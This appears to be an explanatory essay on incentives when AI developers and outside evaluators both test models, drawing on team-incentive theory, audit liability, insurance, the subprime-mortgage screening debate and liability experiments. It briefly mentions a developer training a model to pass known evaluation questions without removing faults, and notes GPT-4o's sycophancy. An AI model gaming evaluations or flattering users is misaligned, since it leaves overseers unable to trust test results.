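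The proof starts with a group working at the best level of effort. Suppose one member slacks off a little and output falls slightly. Nobody knows who slacked, so to deter everyone, the rule must cut each member's pay by at least what that member would have gained from slacking. But at the best level of effort, a little more output is worth just as much as the effort needed to produce it. The lost output is therefore only enough to account for one person's pay cut, while the rule must cut the pay of two or more. The proof also covers rules with sudden bonuses and penalties, so they don't help.

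Holmström's solution was to stop dividing the whole output among the team's members. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed payment if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short. The payments must add up to less than the output, so an outsider has to keep the remainder. For AI testing, the equivalent would be a regulator that fined the developer and the evaluator 100 each for an escaped fault and kept whatever the victims didn't need.

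One such fine might put a small testing organisation out of business. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that Holmström's remedy works for people who don't mind risk but can fail for those who do. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member except one when the result is bad. Among rules that divide all the money, this contract can bring about the best effort in the widest range of cases, but it would be hard to justify to the evaluators who were punished.

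Another solution is to find out who was at fault. *Quality Improvement Incentives and Product Recall Cost Sharing Contracts* describes two contracts under which a manufacturer and a supplier split the cost of a recall after an investigation into its cause. Either contract can get both firms to make the right effort. But those firms make different components, so an investigator can tell whose part broke. When an AI model causes harm, the developer and the evaluator have both missed the same fault, and finding its technical cause doesn't reveal which of them should have tried harder.

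Letting the evaluators see how hard the developer has worked may not help either. Suppose that each would bear the full loss, but the developer goes first and the evaluators can see what it has done. If the developer does nothing, the evaluators face a 20% chance of a fault and respond by working hard enough to find 80% of faults. That leaves only a 4% chance that a fault escapes, but the evaluators have done all the work. The developer's expected cost is 4, compared with about 8.6 when its effort was hidden. To avoid this, evaluators would need the right to send back a model that the developer hadn't tested properly.

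Less liability for the second checker can also mean fewer escapes. In the hidden-effort case, if the developer's share stays at 100% and the evaluators' share is halved, the evaluators find only 12% of what reaches them, but the developer, who can no longer count on them, finds 71%. The escape probability falls from 6.2% to 5.2%. Accounting theory has a similar result. *Evidence of Fraud, Audit Risk and Audit Liability Regimes* compares a rule that may make an auditor pay all the damages with one that makes the auditor pay only a proportion. When auditors choose only how hard to work, a large enough reduction in their liability lowers the risk that fraud gets past them. The result no longer holds when auditors must also judge inconclusive evidence, as evaluators of AI models routinely do.

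### AI agents as checkers

Companies increasingly automate their tests, so it matters whether AI systems respond to incentives as the theory expects people to. Malenfant (2026) built a text game to test this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Each agent has a case in which one option is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. That other agent can either answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35, or give up the reward and pay a fee to look up the danger and warn its partner.

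In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that the team always succeeded if the model looked up the danger and always failed if it didn't. A purely self-interested agent should look only if its share of the team's reward is greater than 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, it needs a share of more than 0.45. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely. It always looked when looking would leave it slightly better off and never when looking would leave it slightly worse off. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved in much the same way.

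Anthropic's models were more generous. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the danger in 46% of the decisions where doing so would leave it worse off, and Fable 5 did so in 98%. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and some of their explanations acknowledged the private loss but put protecting the other agent first. Yet when Malenfant let the agents play the whole game without a script, Fable 5 looked in 56% of cases when looking was free and in only 6% once the fee reached 0.15. An agent's willingness to protect others in one test may be a poor guide to how it would check a colleague's work in another. Malenfant's agents also had exact payoff information, which human evaluators never have.

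### Making a rejection cost something

In the calculations so far, the developer loses nothing when the evaluators catch a fault, because it can repair the fault and still launch on time. This is why relying on the evaluators is so attractive. In practice, a rejection may mean more training, a missed launch date or an awkward meeting with the chief executive.

Let R be what the developer pays each time the second check finds a fault. A fault that the developer misses now costs it something either way, and the best effort becomes

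e = p·[(1 − q)·s·L + q·R] / c

With s = 1, q = 0.5 and R = 100, the developer goes back to finding 80% of faults. The evaluators catch half of the rest, so the escape probability falls to 2%, half what it was without the second check. The penalty restores the original effort because it equals the loss from an escaped fault. The developer loses the same amount whether or not the evaluators catch its mistake, so its effort doesn't depend on q.

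A large enough R can even replace liability, but only if the developer can't persuade the evaluators to overlook faults. If the developer bears none of the loss, an R of 200 also brings its effort back to 80%, but it then has a strong temptation to cheat. It saves 200 by hiding a fault from the evaluators, and might spend some of that money persuading them to look elsewhere. A developer with full liability and an R of 100 gains nothing by hiding a fault, because it pays 100 whether the evaluators or the public find it.

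The equation also shows a disadvantage of painless reviews. OpenAI wants its advisory group's requests to be targeted and to disrupt work as little as possible, which is sensible once someone has found a fault. But a company that made every rejection painless would set R close to zero.

A railway example from *Efficient Teamwork* illustrates how large R should be. A builder has a 1% chance of laying a faulty section of track, which would cause a loss of 10,000. An inspector finds and corrects 99% of faults, at a cost of 100 each. The paper has the builder pay 199 for a faulty section whether or not the inspector catches it. This is the average cost of a fault when there is an inspector: a 99% chance of a repair costing 100, plus a 1% chance of losing 10,000. The inspector receives 200 for correcting a fault and pays 9,800 for missing one, a difference equal to the full loss of 10,000.

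By that standard, an R of 100 is too high for the AI example. Repairs there are free and half of the remaining faults escape, so each fault that leaves the developer costs 50 on average. Charging the developer 50 per fault would lead it to find 40%, which was the cheapest outcome if L covers all the harm. The heavier penalty makes sense when outsiders suffer harm that L leaves out. If R is a fine paid by one party to another, the heavier penalty reduces the total cost once that extra harm exceeds 50 per escaped fault.

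A rejection is also good evidence about the first checker's work. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains that an extra piece of information is worth using in a contract only if it adds to what is already known about how someone behaved. He gives the example of burglary insurance. If precautions affect whether a thief breaks in but not how much the thief takes, the policyholder should pay a fixed amount after any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest, because the amount stolen gives no further evidence about the policyholder's precautions. Similarly, an evaluator who finds a serious fault has learned something about the developer's tests before anyone has been hurt.

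Ye (2026), in the preliminary draft *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, works out when this evidence is better than waiting for the final result. An analyst writes a report, which later reviewers may overturn. The organisation can pay a bonus either when the final version is right or when the analyst's first version survives. Suppose care makes the first report 20 percentage points more likely to be right, and reviewers correct 90% of mistakes and never spoil a correct report. Care then raises the chance that the first version survives by 18 points, but raises the chance that the final version is right by only two, because the reviewers would have corrected most mistakes anyway. A bonus for a correct final version would therefore have to be nine times as large to give the analyst the same incentive to take care.

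If reviewers never make a report worse, the two kinds of bonus work equally well when reviewers correct exactly half of mistakes. If they correct fewer, rewarding the result works better, and if they approve everything, a report's survival carries no information. A company with good evaluators that praises its developers for releases without incidents is therefore mostly praising them for the evaluators' work. It would learn more by counting what the evaluators sent back.

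Counting rejections has side effects, though. *Vendor Certification and Appraisal* looks at a buyer who inspects deliveries and charges the supplier for defective units. When the buyer's inspection is effective, the supplier has reason to inspect everything itself first, which causes delay and other costs that the buyer would rather avoid. The public might want extra inspection by an AI developer, but a developer that knows the evaluators' questions can also train its model to pass, which reduces rejections without removing the faults. Holmström came to think that firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives, and mentions the managers at the bank Wells Fargo who sold phony accounts to earn their bonuses.

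### Auditors and the companies they audit

Auditing is the closest parallel to this arrangement. A company's managers prepare the accounts, an auditor checks them, and investors lose money if both let a false statement through. Feess and Nell (1998), in *The Manager and the Auditor in a Double Moral Hazard Setting*, criticised earlier work for taking the manager's behaviour as given. A liability rule that makes the auditor more careful may make the manager less careful. They assumed that courts can't observe how hard the manager or the auditor worked, so courts can't punish only the careless one.

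In the first contract analysed, the manager and the auditor split the loss from an undetected false statement, and the manager also pays the auditor a fee for each false statement the auditor finds. When the fee and the manager's share of the loss both equal the probability that an efficient auditor would miss a false statement, both parties put in the right amount of effort.

In the AI example, an efficient evaluator misses 56% of the faults that reach it. The developer would therefore bear about 56 of the loss of 100 and pay the evaluator about 56 for every fault it found. Each fault the developer misses then costs it 56, whether or not the evaluator finds it. The evaluator is 100 better off finding a fault than missing it, because it earns a fee of 56 and avoids a loss of 44. Each then finds 44% of the faults that reach it, as in the cheapest combination, and together they pay no more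 than the actual loss. The contract avoids Holmström's result because it also uses whether the second check found anything, whereas in his teams only the joint output was visible.

A court would struggle to set these shares because it would need to know how many faults an efficient evaluator misses. Partly for that reason, Feess and Nell recommend a simpler version in which the auditor is liable for everything, the manager pays a larger fee for each mistake found, and insurance offsets some of the auditor's liability. But in the AI example, the fee would be 125, and the evaluator's insurer would have to pay 125 for a loss of 100. The simpler version works only if the auditor finds more than half of the mistakes, which we can't assume in a field as young as AI evaluation.

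Auditors' professional codes also forbid fees that depend on what the auditor finds. Feess and Nell assume that an auditor never finds fault with a correct statement, but two experts can read the same conversation with an AI model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. An evaluator paid 56 for each fault would therefore have an incentive to exaggerate by reporting doubtful cases as faults.

*Consulting Revenue Sharing, Auditor Effort and Independence* analyses a 2003 American rule and suggests that independence may reduce effort. The rule stopped audit partners from earning money by selling other services to the companies they audited, because a partner hoping to sell consulting might go easy on the accounts. In the analysis, the partners respond by changing how their firm divides liability among them. They report truthfully again but put less effort into the audit. The result is theoretical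 and concerns accounting firms, but it is an example of separation making a check more honest and less thorough.

### Checkers who look for different faults

A second check weakens the first only where the two overlap. Suppose that, besides the faults in the example, one AI model in ten has a different kind of fault that its developers cannot find, perhaps because recognising it requires secret knowledge of weapons that only a government laboratory has. A developer working alone and bearing the full loss would let through four ordinary faults and all ten of the other kind in every hundred models, or 14 in total.

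If the evaluators catch half of the special faults and ignore the ordinary ones, the total falls to nine. The developer knows that nobody will look for ordinary faults after it, so it keeps finding 80% of them. If the evaluators instead catch half of the ordinary faults and none of the special ones, the developer checks less and the total rises to 16. If they manage to catch half of both, the total is 11, which is still worse than if they had ignored the ordinary faults. On these numbers, the evaluators do the most good by leaving ordinary faults to the developer, which already finds most of them, and by telling the developer so.

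This runs against the common instinct to have outsiders repeat the company's tests. Repetition can expose a dishonest or careless report. But if both groups use the same questions and tools, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the developer may not realise how little protection it is getting. Suppose the developer finds only 40% of faults because it expects the evaluators to catch half of what it misses, but they catch only a tenth. The escape probability is then 10.8% instead of the expected 6%.

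### Insurers who watch the people they insure

Unlike an evaluator, an insurer that covers a developer's losses loses money whenever the developer is careless. *Products Liability Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Contributory Negligence* (Higgins, 1980), a working paper by an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, explains that once an insurer has covered a share of someone's losses and fixed the premium, that person gains from taking care only on the uninsured share. Insurers expect this and charge more, so careful customers end up paying for carelessness.

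Higgins's solution is for the insurer to pay only if the customer met an agreed standard of care. Suppose a developer has no evaluators and is insured for half of its losses. Without this condition, it would find 40% of faults and release 12% of its models with a fault. Now suppose the insurer pays only if the developer's tests were good enough to find 80% of faults. Meeting the standard costs the developer 10 in total, made up of 8 in effort and 2 in uninsured losses. If it falls short, it has no cover and its costs are at least 12. It therefore meets the standard, and the escape probability returns to 4%. The same condition would work if the insurance covered the whole loss.

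*Outsourcing Regulation*, a 2012 law review paper condensed in an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that insurance often reduces carelessness. Insurers charge less to customers who take precautions, and pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfill sites. The insurance industry also developed many of the fire-safety standards that builders later adopted. Insurers can refuse to pay a claim if the customer lied on the application, so they don't have to check every application in advance.

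According to the article, product liability insurers assess each manufacturer separately and ask about its designs and quality controls, while health insurers rarely know which products their customers buy. By the same reasoning, an insurer that covered one AI developer's liability would have more reason to study that developer's testing than would thousands of insurers that each covered a few of the victims.

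Such an insurer would still care only about the losses it had agreed to pay. If a policy pays at most 100 and a fault could cause 10,000 in damage, the insurer gains nothing from preventing the other 9,900. It also has to estimate the chance of harms that may never have happened before, without the long accident record that car insurers use to set prices.

Checking whether a customer met the standard also costs money. Higgins noted that if investigating is expensive compared with the cost of carelessness, insurers would compete to be known for not invoking the clause, and customers would then ignore the standard. The developer with half its losses insured would go back to finding 40% of its faults.

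## What happened when lenders could sell the loans they had screened

In the decade before the financial crisis of 2007, American mortgage lending gave economists a way to test this theory on real checkers. Before making a loan, a lender screens the borrower to estimate how likely they are to repay. Screening takes staff time, and outsiders can't see how well it is done. A lender that keeps the loan bears the loss from poor screening when the borrower defaults, while one that sells the loan passes most of that loss to the buyer. Lenders sold millions of loans, and their records show which borrowers later stopped paying.

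They sold the loans through securitisation. A financial firm buys thousands of mortgages, pools them, and sells investors the right to a share of the borrowers' repayments. In the subprime market, which charged riskier borrowers higher rates, lenders securitised less than 30% of their lending in 1995 and more than 80% in 2006, according to Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*

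The economists needed two groups of nearly identical borrowers whose loans differed in how easily a lender could sell them. Comparing the loans that lenders sold with those they kept can mislead, because lenders and buyers choose which loans are sold. Comparing 1995 with 2006 can also mislead, because house prices and much else changed in between.

### Borrowers just above and just below 620

Keys and colleagues compared loans to borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620. Most American lenders use the FICO score, which draws on a person's borrowing history to rank their risk of missing payments or going bankrupt in the next two years. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised caution with borrowers who scored below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private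 investors went on treating 620 as a dividing line, so lenders could sell loans made to borrowers with 621 more easily than loans made to borrowers with 619. The two groups are otherwise almost the same. If lenders screened them equally well, borrowers with 621 should default very slightly less often.

Investors bought loans based on "hard" information that fits in a spreadsheet, such as the credit score, the interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They did not see the "soft" information that a loan officer might pick up by asking whether the borrower's income was likely to last. Collecting soft information took effort, and investors would not pay lenders for it. If lenders screened less carefully as a result, the effect should be clearest where soft information mattered most, so Keys and colleagues concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers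 gave no proof of income.

Their database covered more than 90% of securitised subprime loans, including about 1.08 million low-documentation loans for home purchases between 2001 and 2006. Lenders had made and sold roughly twice as many of these loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to those just below it, although the number of Americans with each score changes smoothly across that range. Borrowers just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted more often.

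In the version published in 2010, Keys and colleagues put the difference at around 10–25%. The average default rate was about 5%, so this amounts to between five and ten extra defaults in every thousand loans. Their April 2008 draft had put it at "around 20%", and they had changed this to the published range by that December. The estimate also depends on the method. The published range comes from loans within five points of the cut-off. When they instead fitted curves to default rates across all scores, they estimated a jump of 2.3 percentage points for loans made in 2005, when the average rate was 7.8%, and found no clear jump for 2001.

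Lenders might have sold their bad loans above 620 and kept the good ones, which would produce the same pattern without any change in screening. To check, Keys and colleagues looked at independent lenders, which took no deposits and sold every loan they could. Borrowers just below 620 were still about 15% less likely to default than those just above. Interest rates and loan sizes relative to house values were also nearly identical on both sides of 620, so different terms hadn't attracted different borrowers.

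For loans with full documentation, the corresponding cut-off was 600. Lenders sold about twice as many loans just above it as just below, but Keys and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference in defaults. They concluded that resale had weakened screening only where soft information mattered. The evidence for that conclusion is not clear-cut, because one of their estimates for fully documented loans was a jump in defaults of about one percentage point, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, compared with about two points for low-documentation loans.

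Two state laws against abusive lending provided a further test. Georgia's, passed in 2002, and New Jersey's, passed soon afterwards, exposed buyers of mortgages to legal claims. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools that contained Georgia loans. While the laws were at their strictest, the jump in the number of sold loans at a credit score of 620 shrank by about 95%, and borrowers just above that score defaulted less than those just below it, as their scores would predict. Before the laws and after legislators softened them, the two groups in these states defaulted at similar rates. This is consistent with lenders screening more carefully when they expected to have to keep a loan, though the estimates were only borderline statistically significant.

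### Who drew the line at 620

Everything above holds only if investors chose the cut-off. In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Bubb and Kaufman (2009) argued that lenders would have used a cut-off even if they had kept every loan.

Investigating an applicant properly has a fixed cost, because someone has to hold an interview or go through the file by hand. Let x be the chance that a borrower repays, judging by the score alone. Let c be the cost of an investigation, as a fraction of the loan, and s the share of future defaulters that it exposes. Investigating then saves the lender an expected (1 − x)·s of the money it would have lent, and is worth doing when this is more than c. In other words, the lender investigates when

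x < 1 − c/s

Suppose an investigation costs 2.5% of the loan and exposes half of the people who would default. The lender investigates applicants whose risk of default is above 5% and approves the rest without investigating. Just below this cut-off, 5% of borrowers default. Just above it, the lender has turned away half of the future defaulters, so only about 2.6% of borrowers default. Borrowers just below the cut-off therefore default almost twice as often as those just above it, even though the lender has not sold any loans.

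Bubb and Kaufman found some support for this in the history of the rule. In 1995 Fannie Mae told lenders that borrowers scoring 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults, and recommended that lenders look more closely at low scorers. It did not refuse to buy loans to borrowers below 620, and said in 1997 that it set no minimum score. Most lenders ran applications through software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac that could approve a loan in minutes or refer it to a person, and Bubb and Kaufman thought it likely that the software used the 620 line. By 2011 Bubb and Kaufman were tracing the lenders' cut-offs directly to the two companies' underwriting guidelines. This blurs the distinction somewhat, because the companies that wrote the lenders' rule were also the largest buyers of their loans.

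A better test looks at what share of loans the lenders sold on each side of the line. Keys and colleagues had records only of loans that lenders had sold, and the number of those depends on two things:

chance that an applicant ends up with a sold loan = chance of getting a loan × chance that the lender sells it

If 100 people apply on each side of the cut-off, a lender might make 40 loans below it and sell 36, and make 80 above it and sell 72. The number of loans sold doubles, but the lender sells 90% of its loans on both sides, so it has the same reason to be careful.

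Bubb and Kaufman used records from 18 large firms that collect mortgage payments, including records of loans that lenders had kept. They examined loans made between 2003 and 2007. They separated conforming loans, which were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, from larger "jumbo" loans, which went almost entirely to private buyers. They also examined low-documentation loans of both sizes. The ranges below come from two statistical methods.

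| Type of loan | Change in default rate on crossing 620 | Change in share of loans sold |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming | Up 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points | Up 0.4 to 0.6 points |
| Low-documentation | Up 5.9 points (one method) | Down 0.7 to 1.4 points |
| Jumbo | Up 1.4 to 2.8 points, but possibly by chance | Up 4.7 to 5.8 points |

The low-documentation row undermines the original study the most. Defaults jumped sharply at 620, which suggests that lenders did screen less above that score, but they were no more likely to sell those loans than loans below it. A difference in resale therefore can't explain the weaker screening.

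Bubb and Kaufman also disputed the evidence from Georgia and New Jersey. The laws exposed loan buyers to claims, but they also restricted several lending practices, which could have changed defaults directly. Compared with neighbouring states, the share of loans that lenders sold rose by 2.7 percentage points in Georgia while its law was at full strength, and barely changed in New Jersey. But these figures combine conforming and jumbo loans, and Bubb and Kaufman had relatively few records from 2003 and earlier, so they might have missed a fall confined to subprime loans.

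Their own theory has a gap too. In its simplest form, the lender turns away only people who would have defaulted, so in the example above the number of loans should rise by less than 3% at the cut-off. Among conforming loans it rose by about 54%. Lenders must have turned away or discouraged many applicants below 620 who would have repaid. Lenders also seem to have asked a larger share of applicants below 620 for proof of income, which would move those applicants out of the low-documentation category and help explain why there were fewer low-documentation loans below the cut-off.

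### The 2012 reply

Three of the original four economists returned to the question in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), using data on loans that banks had kept as well as loans they had sold. They again found that securitisation had affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans that lenders sold and the time it took to sell them. The change was in how lenders assessed characteristics that they did not report to investors.

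The second channel matters because a lender bears the risk of default until it sells the loan. Suppose a lender eventually sells 90% of its loans on both sides of 620, but takes one month to sell those above the line and five months to sell those below it. It then has more reason to screen the borrowers below the line. Bubb and Kaufman's main test would miss this kind of difference because they checked six months after each loan was made whether the lender had sold it, and most sales had happened by then.

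After this reply, *Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) still maintained that the cut-offs came from guidelines for lenders, and that lenders changed their screening at these scores even when the probability of a sale did not change. It concluded that the cut-offs can't be used to measure how resale affects lenders' care in screening.

Both sides accept that lenders screened less carefully just above 620 and that more of those borrowers defaulted as a result, but they disagree about what caused the weaker screening. The reply makes it plausible that resale contributed in the subprime low-documentation market, where lenders had the greatest information advantage over buyers. The 10–25% figure isn't a safe general estimate of the effect of letting a checker pass on the loss, because some or all of that difference may reflect lenders' ordinary decisions about where investigating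 was worth the money. Comparing borrowers a few points apart also doesn't show how much resale changed screening across the whole market.

### When the seller keeps the worst loans

The first checker cannot always pass on a loss as easily as it expects. *Securitization and Loan Performance* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) uses the records of all 721,767 home loans that one large American bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008. The bank sold 89% of these loans. The records include everything the bank recorded about each borrower when it made the loan, far more than most researchers had.

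They found that the bank screened loans less carefully when it was more likely to sell them. The jump in missed payments just above a credit score of 620 remained, or even grew, after they adjusted for differences in what the bank had recorded. The bank therefore seems to have been less careful about checking qualities that are hard to write down, as the original study suggested. This doesn't settle who set the cutoff, because under Bubb and Kaufman's theory, sales and defaults can also jump together if wary buyers leave more of the closely investigated loans with the lender.

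Yet the loans that the bank kept performed worse than those it sold. The bank often offered a loan for sale several months after making it. By then, buyers could learn whether the borrower had started to miss payments or whether house prices in the neighbourhood had fallen, and they chose the better loans. The bank had screened loans less carefully because it expected to sell them, and it was left with many of those loans. By early 2009, borrowers had fallen behind on 28% of the loans it made in this period.

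A researcher who only compared sold loans with kept ones would have concluded that selling loans improved them. Comparing AI models that were evaluated externally with those that weren't could be similarly misleading. If companies send their most worrying models to outside evaluators, those models may cause more trouble than the rest even if the evaluators do excellent work.

The bank was unusual in that it relied heavily on outside brokers to find borrowers, and a larger share of its loans were low-documentation than in the market as a whole. But its experience shows that a checker's effort depends on the share of the loss it expects to bear, which may be much smaller than the share it ends up bearing.

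### How buyers tried to keep lenders careful

Loan buyers had several defences against careless lenders. At the bank Jiang and colleagues studied, private buyers usually asked for a random sample of 5–10% of the mortgages on offer, with their full records, and some also asked for a sample of the worst ones. Private buyers could also insist on a right to return any loan that went bad early, usually within 90 to 120 days after the bank made it.

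A clause like that makes the lender bear the whole loss if a loan fails in the first few months, and none of it afterwards. The lender has good reason to turn away someone who will never make a payment, but much less reason to worry about someone who will run out of money in a year. Keys and colleagues found that the gap in defaults at 620 opened about four months after lenders made the loans, shortly after the period when they typically had to take back failed loans. The timing suggests that the clause affected screening, though a loan also has to be a few months old before it can be 60 days late.

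Buyers could instead leave more of the risk with the lender. In the jumbo market, lenders sold about five percentage points more of their loans above 620 than below it. Bubb and Kaufman read this as a sign that private buyers understood the problem and left more loans with lenders below 620, where careful screening mattered most. The direction of the gap fits that explanation, but its size looks far too small in their own model. At the cut-off, an investigation is only just worth its cost to a lender that bears the entire loss. A lender that could sell even a modest share of such loans would stop investigating, so a buyer relying on this method alone would have to leave nearly all of them with the lender. Either the buyers were also using other methods, or they protected themselves only partly.

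The same arithmetic is a problem for any rule that makes every seller keep a fixed fraction of the risk. A small share may be enough where checking is cheap and catches a lot, but nearly useless where checking is expensive. Keys and colleagues add that making lenders keep more risk is less useful when buyers already have plenty of hard information. Neither their study nor Bubb and Kaufman's tested such a rule.

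Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac depended more on inspection. Until 1982 their staff reviewed the file of every loan they bought. They then switched to random samples, and a Freddie Mac employee told Bubb and Kaufman that the two companies sampled more heavily just below 620 than just above. They could also stop buying from a lender whose loans failed unusually often or broke their guidelines. Because they bought so many of the market's loans, this could cut off a large part of the lender's funding. Fannie Mae stopped buying from New Century, a large subprime lender, in March 2007.

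Bubb and Kaufman think this explains why the share of conforming loans that lenders sold hardly changed at 620, since buyers that could inspect loans and punish lenders had no need to leave loans with the lender. But they did not measure whether the inspections improved screening, and they acknowledge that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may simply have failed to notice the danger. Keys, Seru and Vig compared the prime and subprime markets and reached a similar conclusion, finding signs that closer monitoring of lenders and more hard information may limit carelessness.

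### From loans to AI models

The distinction between hard and soft information applies well to AI testing. An approver who sees only benchmark scores is much like an investor who sees only credit scores. The people who spent time with the model may have noticed something that no score captures, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If the approver rewards them only for the scores, they have less reason to keep looking for anything else. The lending evidence suggests that people first get careless in the work the next person can't see, so a summary that looks as thorough as last year's is weak evidence that the testing was equally thorough.

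AI testing also has cut-offs, and they are open to the same dispute. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds on its tests, and a model that stays below them gets less scrutiny. An outsider who found more faults in models just under a threshold than in models just over it might accuse the company of relying on the score to avoid work. Bubb and Kaufman's argument would apply here too, because a deep investigation is expensive and a sensible company has to stop somewhere.

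The financial relationships are less alike. A lender that sold a mortgage received cash and passed on most of the potential loss, whereas an AI company that hands its testing to an outside laboratory usually remains exposed to lawsuits and bad publicity. A mortgage buyer could also return a failed loan or refuse to deal with the lender again. Outside testers have no comparable power over an AI company, and returning a model to its developer would not undo an attack it had already helped with. The period of internal use before a model's public release is the closest parallel to the months in which buyers watched a loan's first payments.

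The greatest difference between lending and AI releases is that lending produces enough cases to measure a small change in the failure rate. Distinguishing a default rate of 5% from one of 6% by the usual statistical standards takes about 8,000 loans in each group, and Keys and colleagues had over a million in total. If careless testing doubled the chance of a severe AI accident from one release in 1,000 to two in 1,000, detecting the change by the same standards would take about 23,500 releases in each group, more than the large AI companies will produce in any useful length of time. Researchers could instead count smaller faults, such as those that evaluators send back to developers, but a company that gets better at catching common faults may be no better at catching the rare ones that do the most damage.

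## Experiments on liability and on second checks

Researchers could not randomly assign mortgage lenders to keep or sell their loans, which is partly why economists still disagree about what happened at a credit score of 620. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who pays when something goes wrong and record exactly how much each person spends on preventing it. But the participants are usually students playing for a few euros in sessions that last about an hour.

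### Paying to prevent an accident

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) compared three legal rules in an experiment with 192 students at the University of Jena. The students first earned their money by adding up two-digit numbers, and the 12 who did worst went home. Each of the others then had 40 units, worth about €6.70, and faced a 5% risk of causing an accident in every round. For one unit, about 17 cents, a player could cut that round's risk to 1%. An accident wiped out the money of another student in the room, who could do nothing to prevent it.

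With no liability, the player who caused the accident lost nothing. Under strict liability, the player had to compensate the victim, up to the amount they owned, even if they had taken the precaution. Under negligence, the player had to pay only if they had skipped the precaution in that round. Even when the victim had only 30 units to lose, the precaution saved a strictly liable player 1.2 units on average (4% of 30) and cost 1 unit. A purely self-interested player would therefore always buy the precaution under either liability rule and never buy it without liability.

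| | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of rounds with the precaution | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Observed share, averaged over players | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Players who almost never bought it | 27% | 8% | 10% |
| Players who almost always bought it | 20% | 37% | 43% |

Liability made people more careful, but the effect was about a fifth of what the theory predicts. At the observed rates, the average risk of an accident per round was 3% without liability and between 2.2% and 2.4% with it. For self-interested players, the risk would have been 5% without liability and 1% with it. The small difference between strict liability and negligence could easily be chance.

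Much of the difference came from people who described themselves as selfish. Without liability, they bought the precaution less often than the others did. With liability, there was no clear difference between the two groups. A contract that removes a company's liability might therefore reduce its testers' checking effort only a little if they care about the public, but a lot if they don't.

The experiment was an easy test of liability in two ways. First, the computer recorded whether each player had taken the precaution, so the negligence rule was always applied correctly, whereas a court would have to reconstruct how carefully a developer had tested its model. Second, players were no less careful in the half of the sessions where the victim had 50 units, more than the player could repay, but those players could lose everything they had. That was more than they would have paid a victim with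 30 units, so they had a stronger reason to take care. A company facing damages of a hundred times its assets is in a very different position.

### Sharing losses over ten rounds

Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, studied how people behave when they share their losses instead of escaping them entirely. The 112 participants, students in Magdeburg, each received €1.50 per round and risked losing €1 of it. They could spend up to 50 cents on prevention. Each cent lowered the chance of a loss by two percentage points, so spending the full 50 cents removed the risk.

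Half of the students played one version alone and bore their own losses. All 112 also played in groups of four that split every loss equally, so each player bore 25% of it. A cent spent on prevention saved a player two cents on average in the solo game but only half a cent in the group game. Someone who cared only about their own money, and did not enjoy gambling, would therefore spend all 50 cents alone and nothing in a group.

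Players spent an average of 44 cents when they bore losses alone and 28 cents when they shared them in a group. Their chance of causing a loss was 12% alone and 43% in a group. The predicted chances were 0% and 100%, so sharing losses had a large effect, but less than a third of the predicted one.

Spending in the group game declined steadily, which the average does not show. In the first round, players spent 35 cents in the group game, not far below the 43 cents they spent when playing alone. By the tenth round, they were spending 21 cents in the group game, while spending in the solo game had risen slightly to 45 cents. The share of group players who spent nothing rose from 10% to 30%.

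Players tended to spend less on care after others in their group had suffered losses, as though unwilling to keep paying for it when the others apparently weren't. After a loss of their own, they spent about two cents more in the next round, even though the extra spending did not pay for itself. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer interpret this as a sense of responsibility towards the group that gradually weakened as other members suffered losses. They point to a similar pattern in an earlier study of American savings institutions in the 1930s. Institutions that had recently obtained deposit insurance took fewer risks than uninsured ones, but after about five years they took more.

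Angelova and colleagues found no such decline over their ten rounds. Their players learned about accidents that others caused, but these cost them nothing. The decline may therefore depend on paying for other people's apparent carelessness, as well as being partly protected from one's own losses. If so, a developer's tests could get worse over several releases under an unchanged contract, because the developer keeps paying for faults that it thinks the evaluators should have caught.

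### The taxi passenger with an expense account

People who don't bear a cost may also receive worse work, because others expect them not to check it. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2013) tested this on taxi drivers in Athens, who did not know they were in an experiment. Four research assistants took 256 rides over nine days in March 2013. They told every driver that they were not from Athens and asked for a receipt. On half of the rides, they added that they needed the receipt to get reimbursed by their employer.

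The four assistants travelled the same route one or two minutes apart, two with the extra sentence and two without it, so traffic and weather affected both groups alike. The researchers worked out the correct fare from the distance recorded by a satellite logger. A ride of average length, nearly 16 kilometres, cost about €12 at the daytime tariff. The researchers counted a driver as overcharging if at least 5% of the price was unjustified, for example because of an invented surcharge or the wrong tariff.

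According to the 2013 working paper, passengers who mentioned their employer were about 13% more likely to pay too much. Drivers were no more likely to take them on a detour, although drivers also earn more from a longer route. One plausible reason is that a detour would still waste the passenger's time, even if the employer paid for the extra distance.

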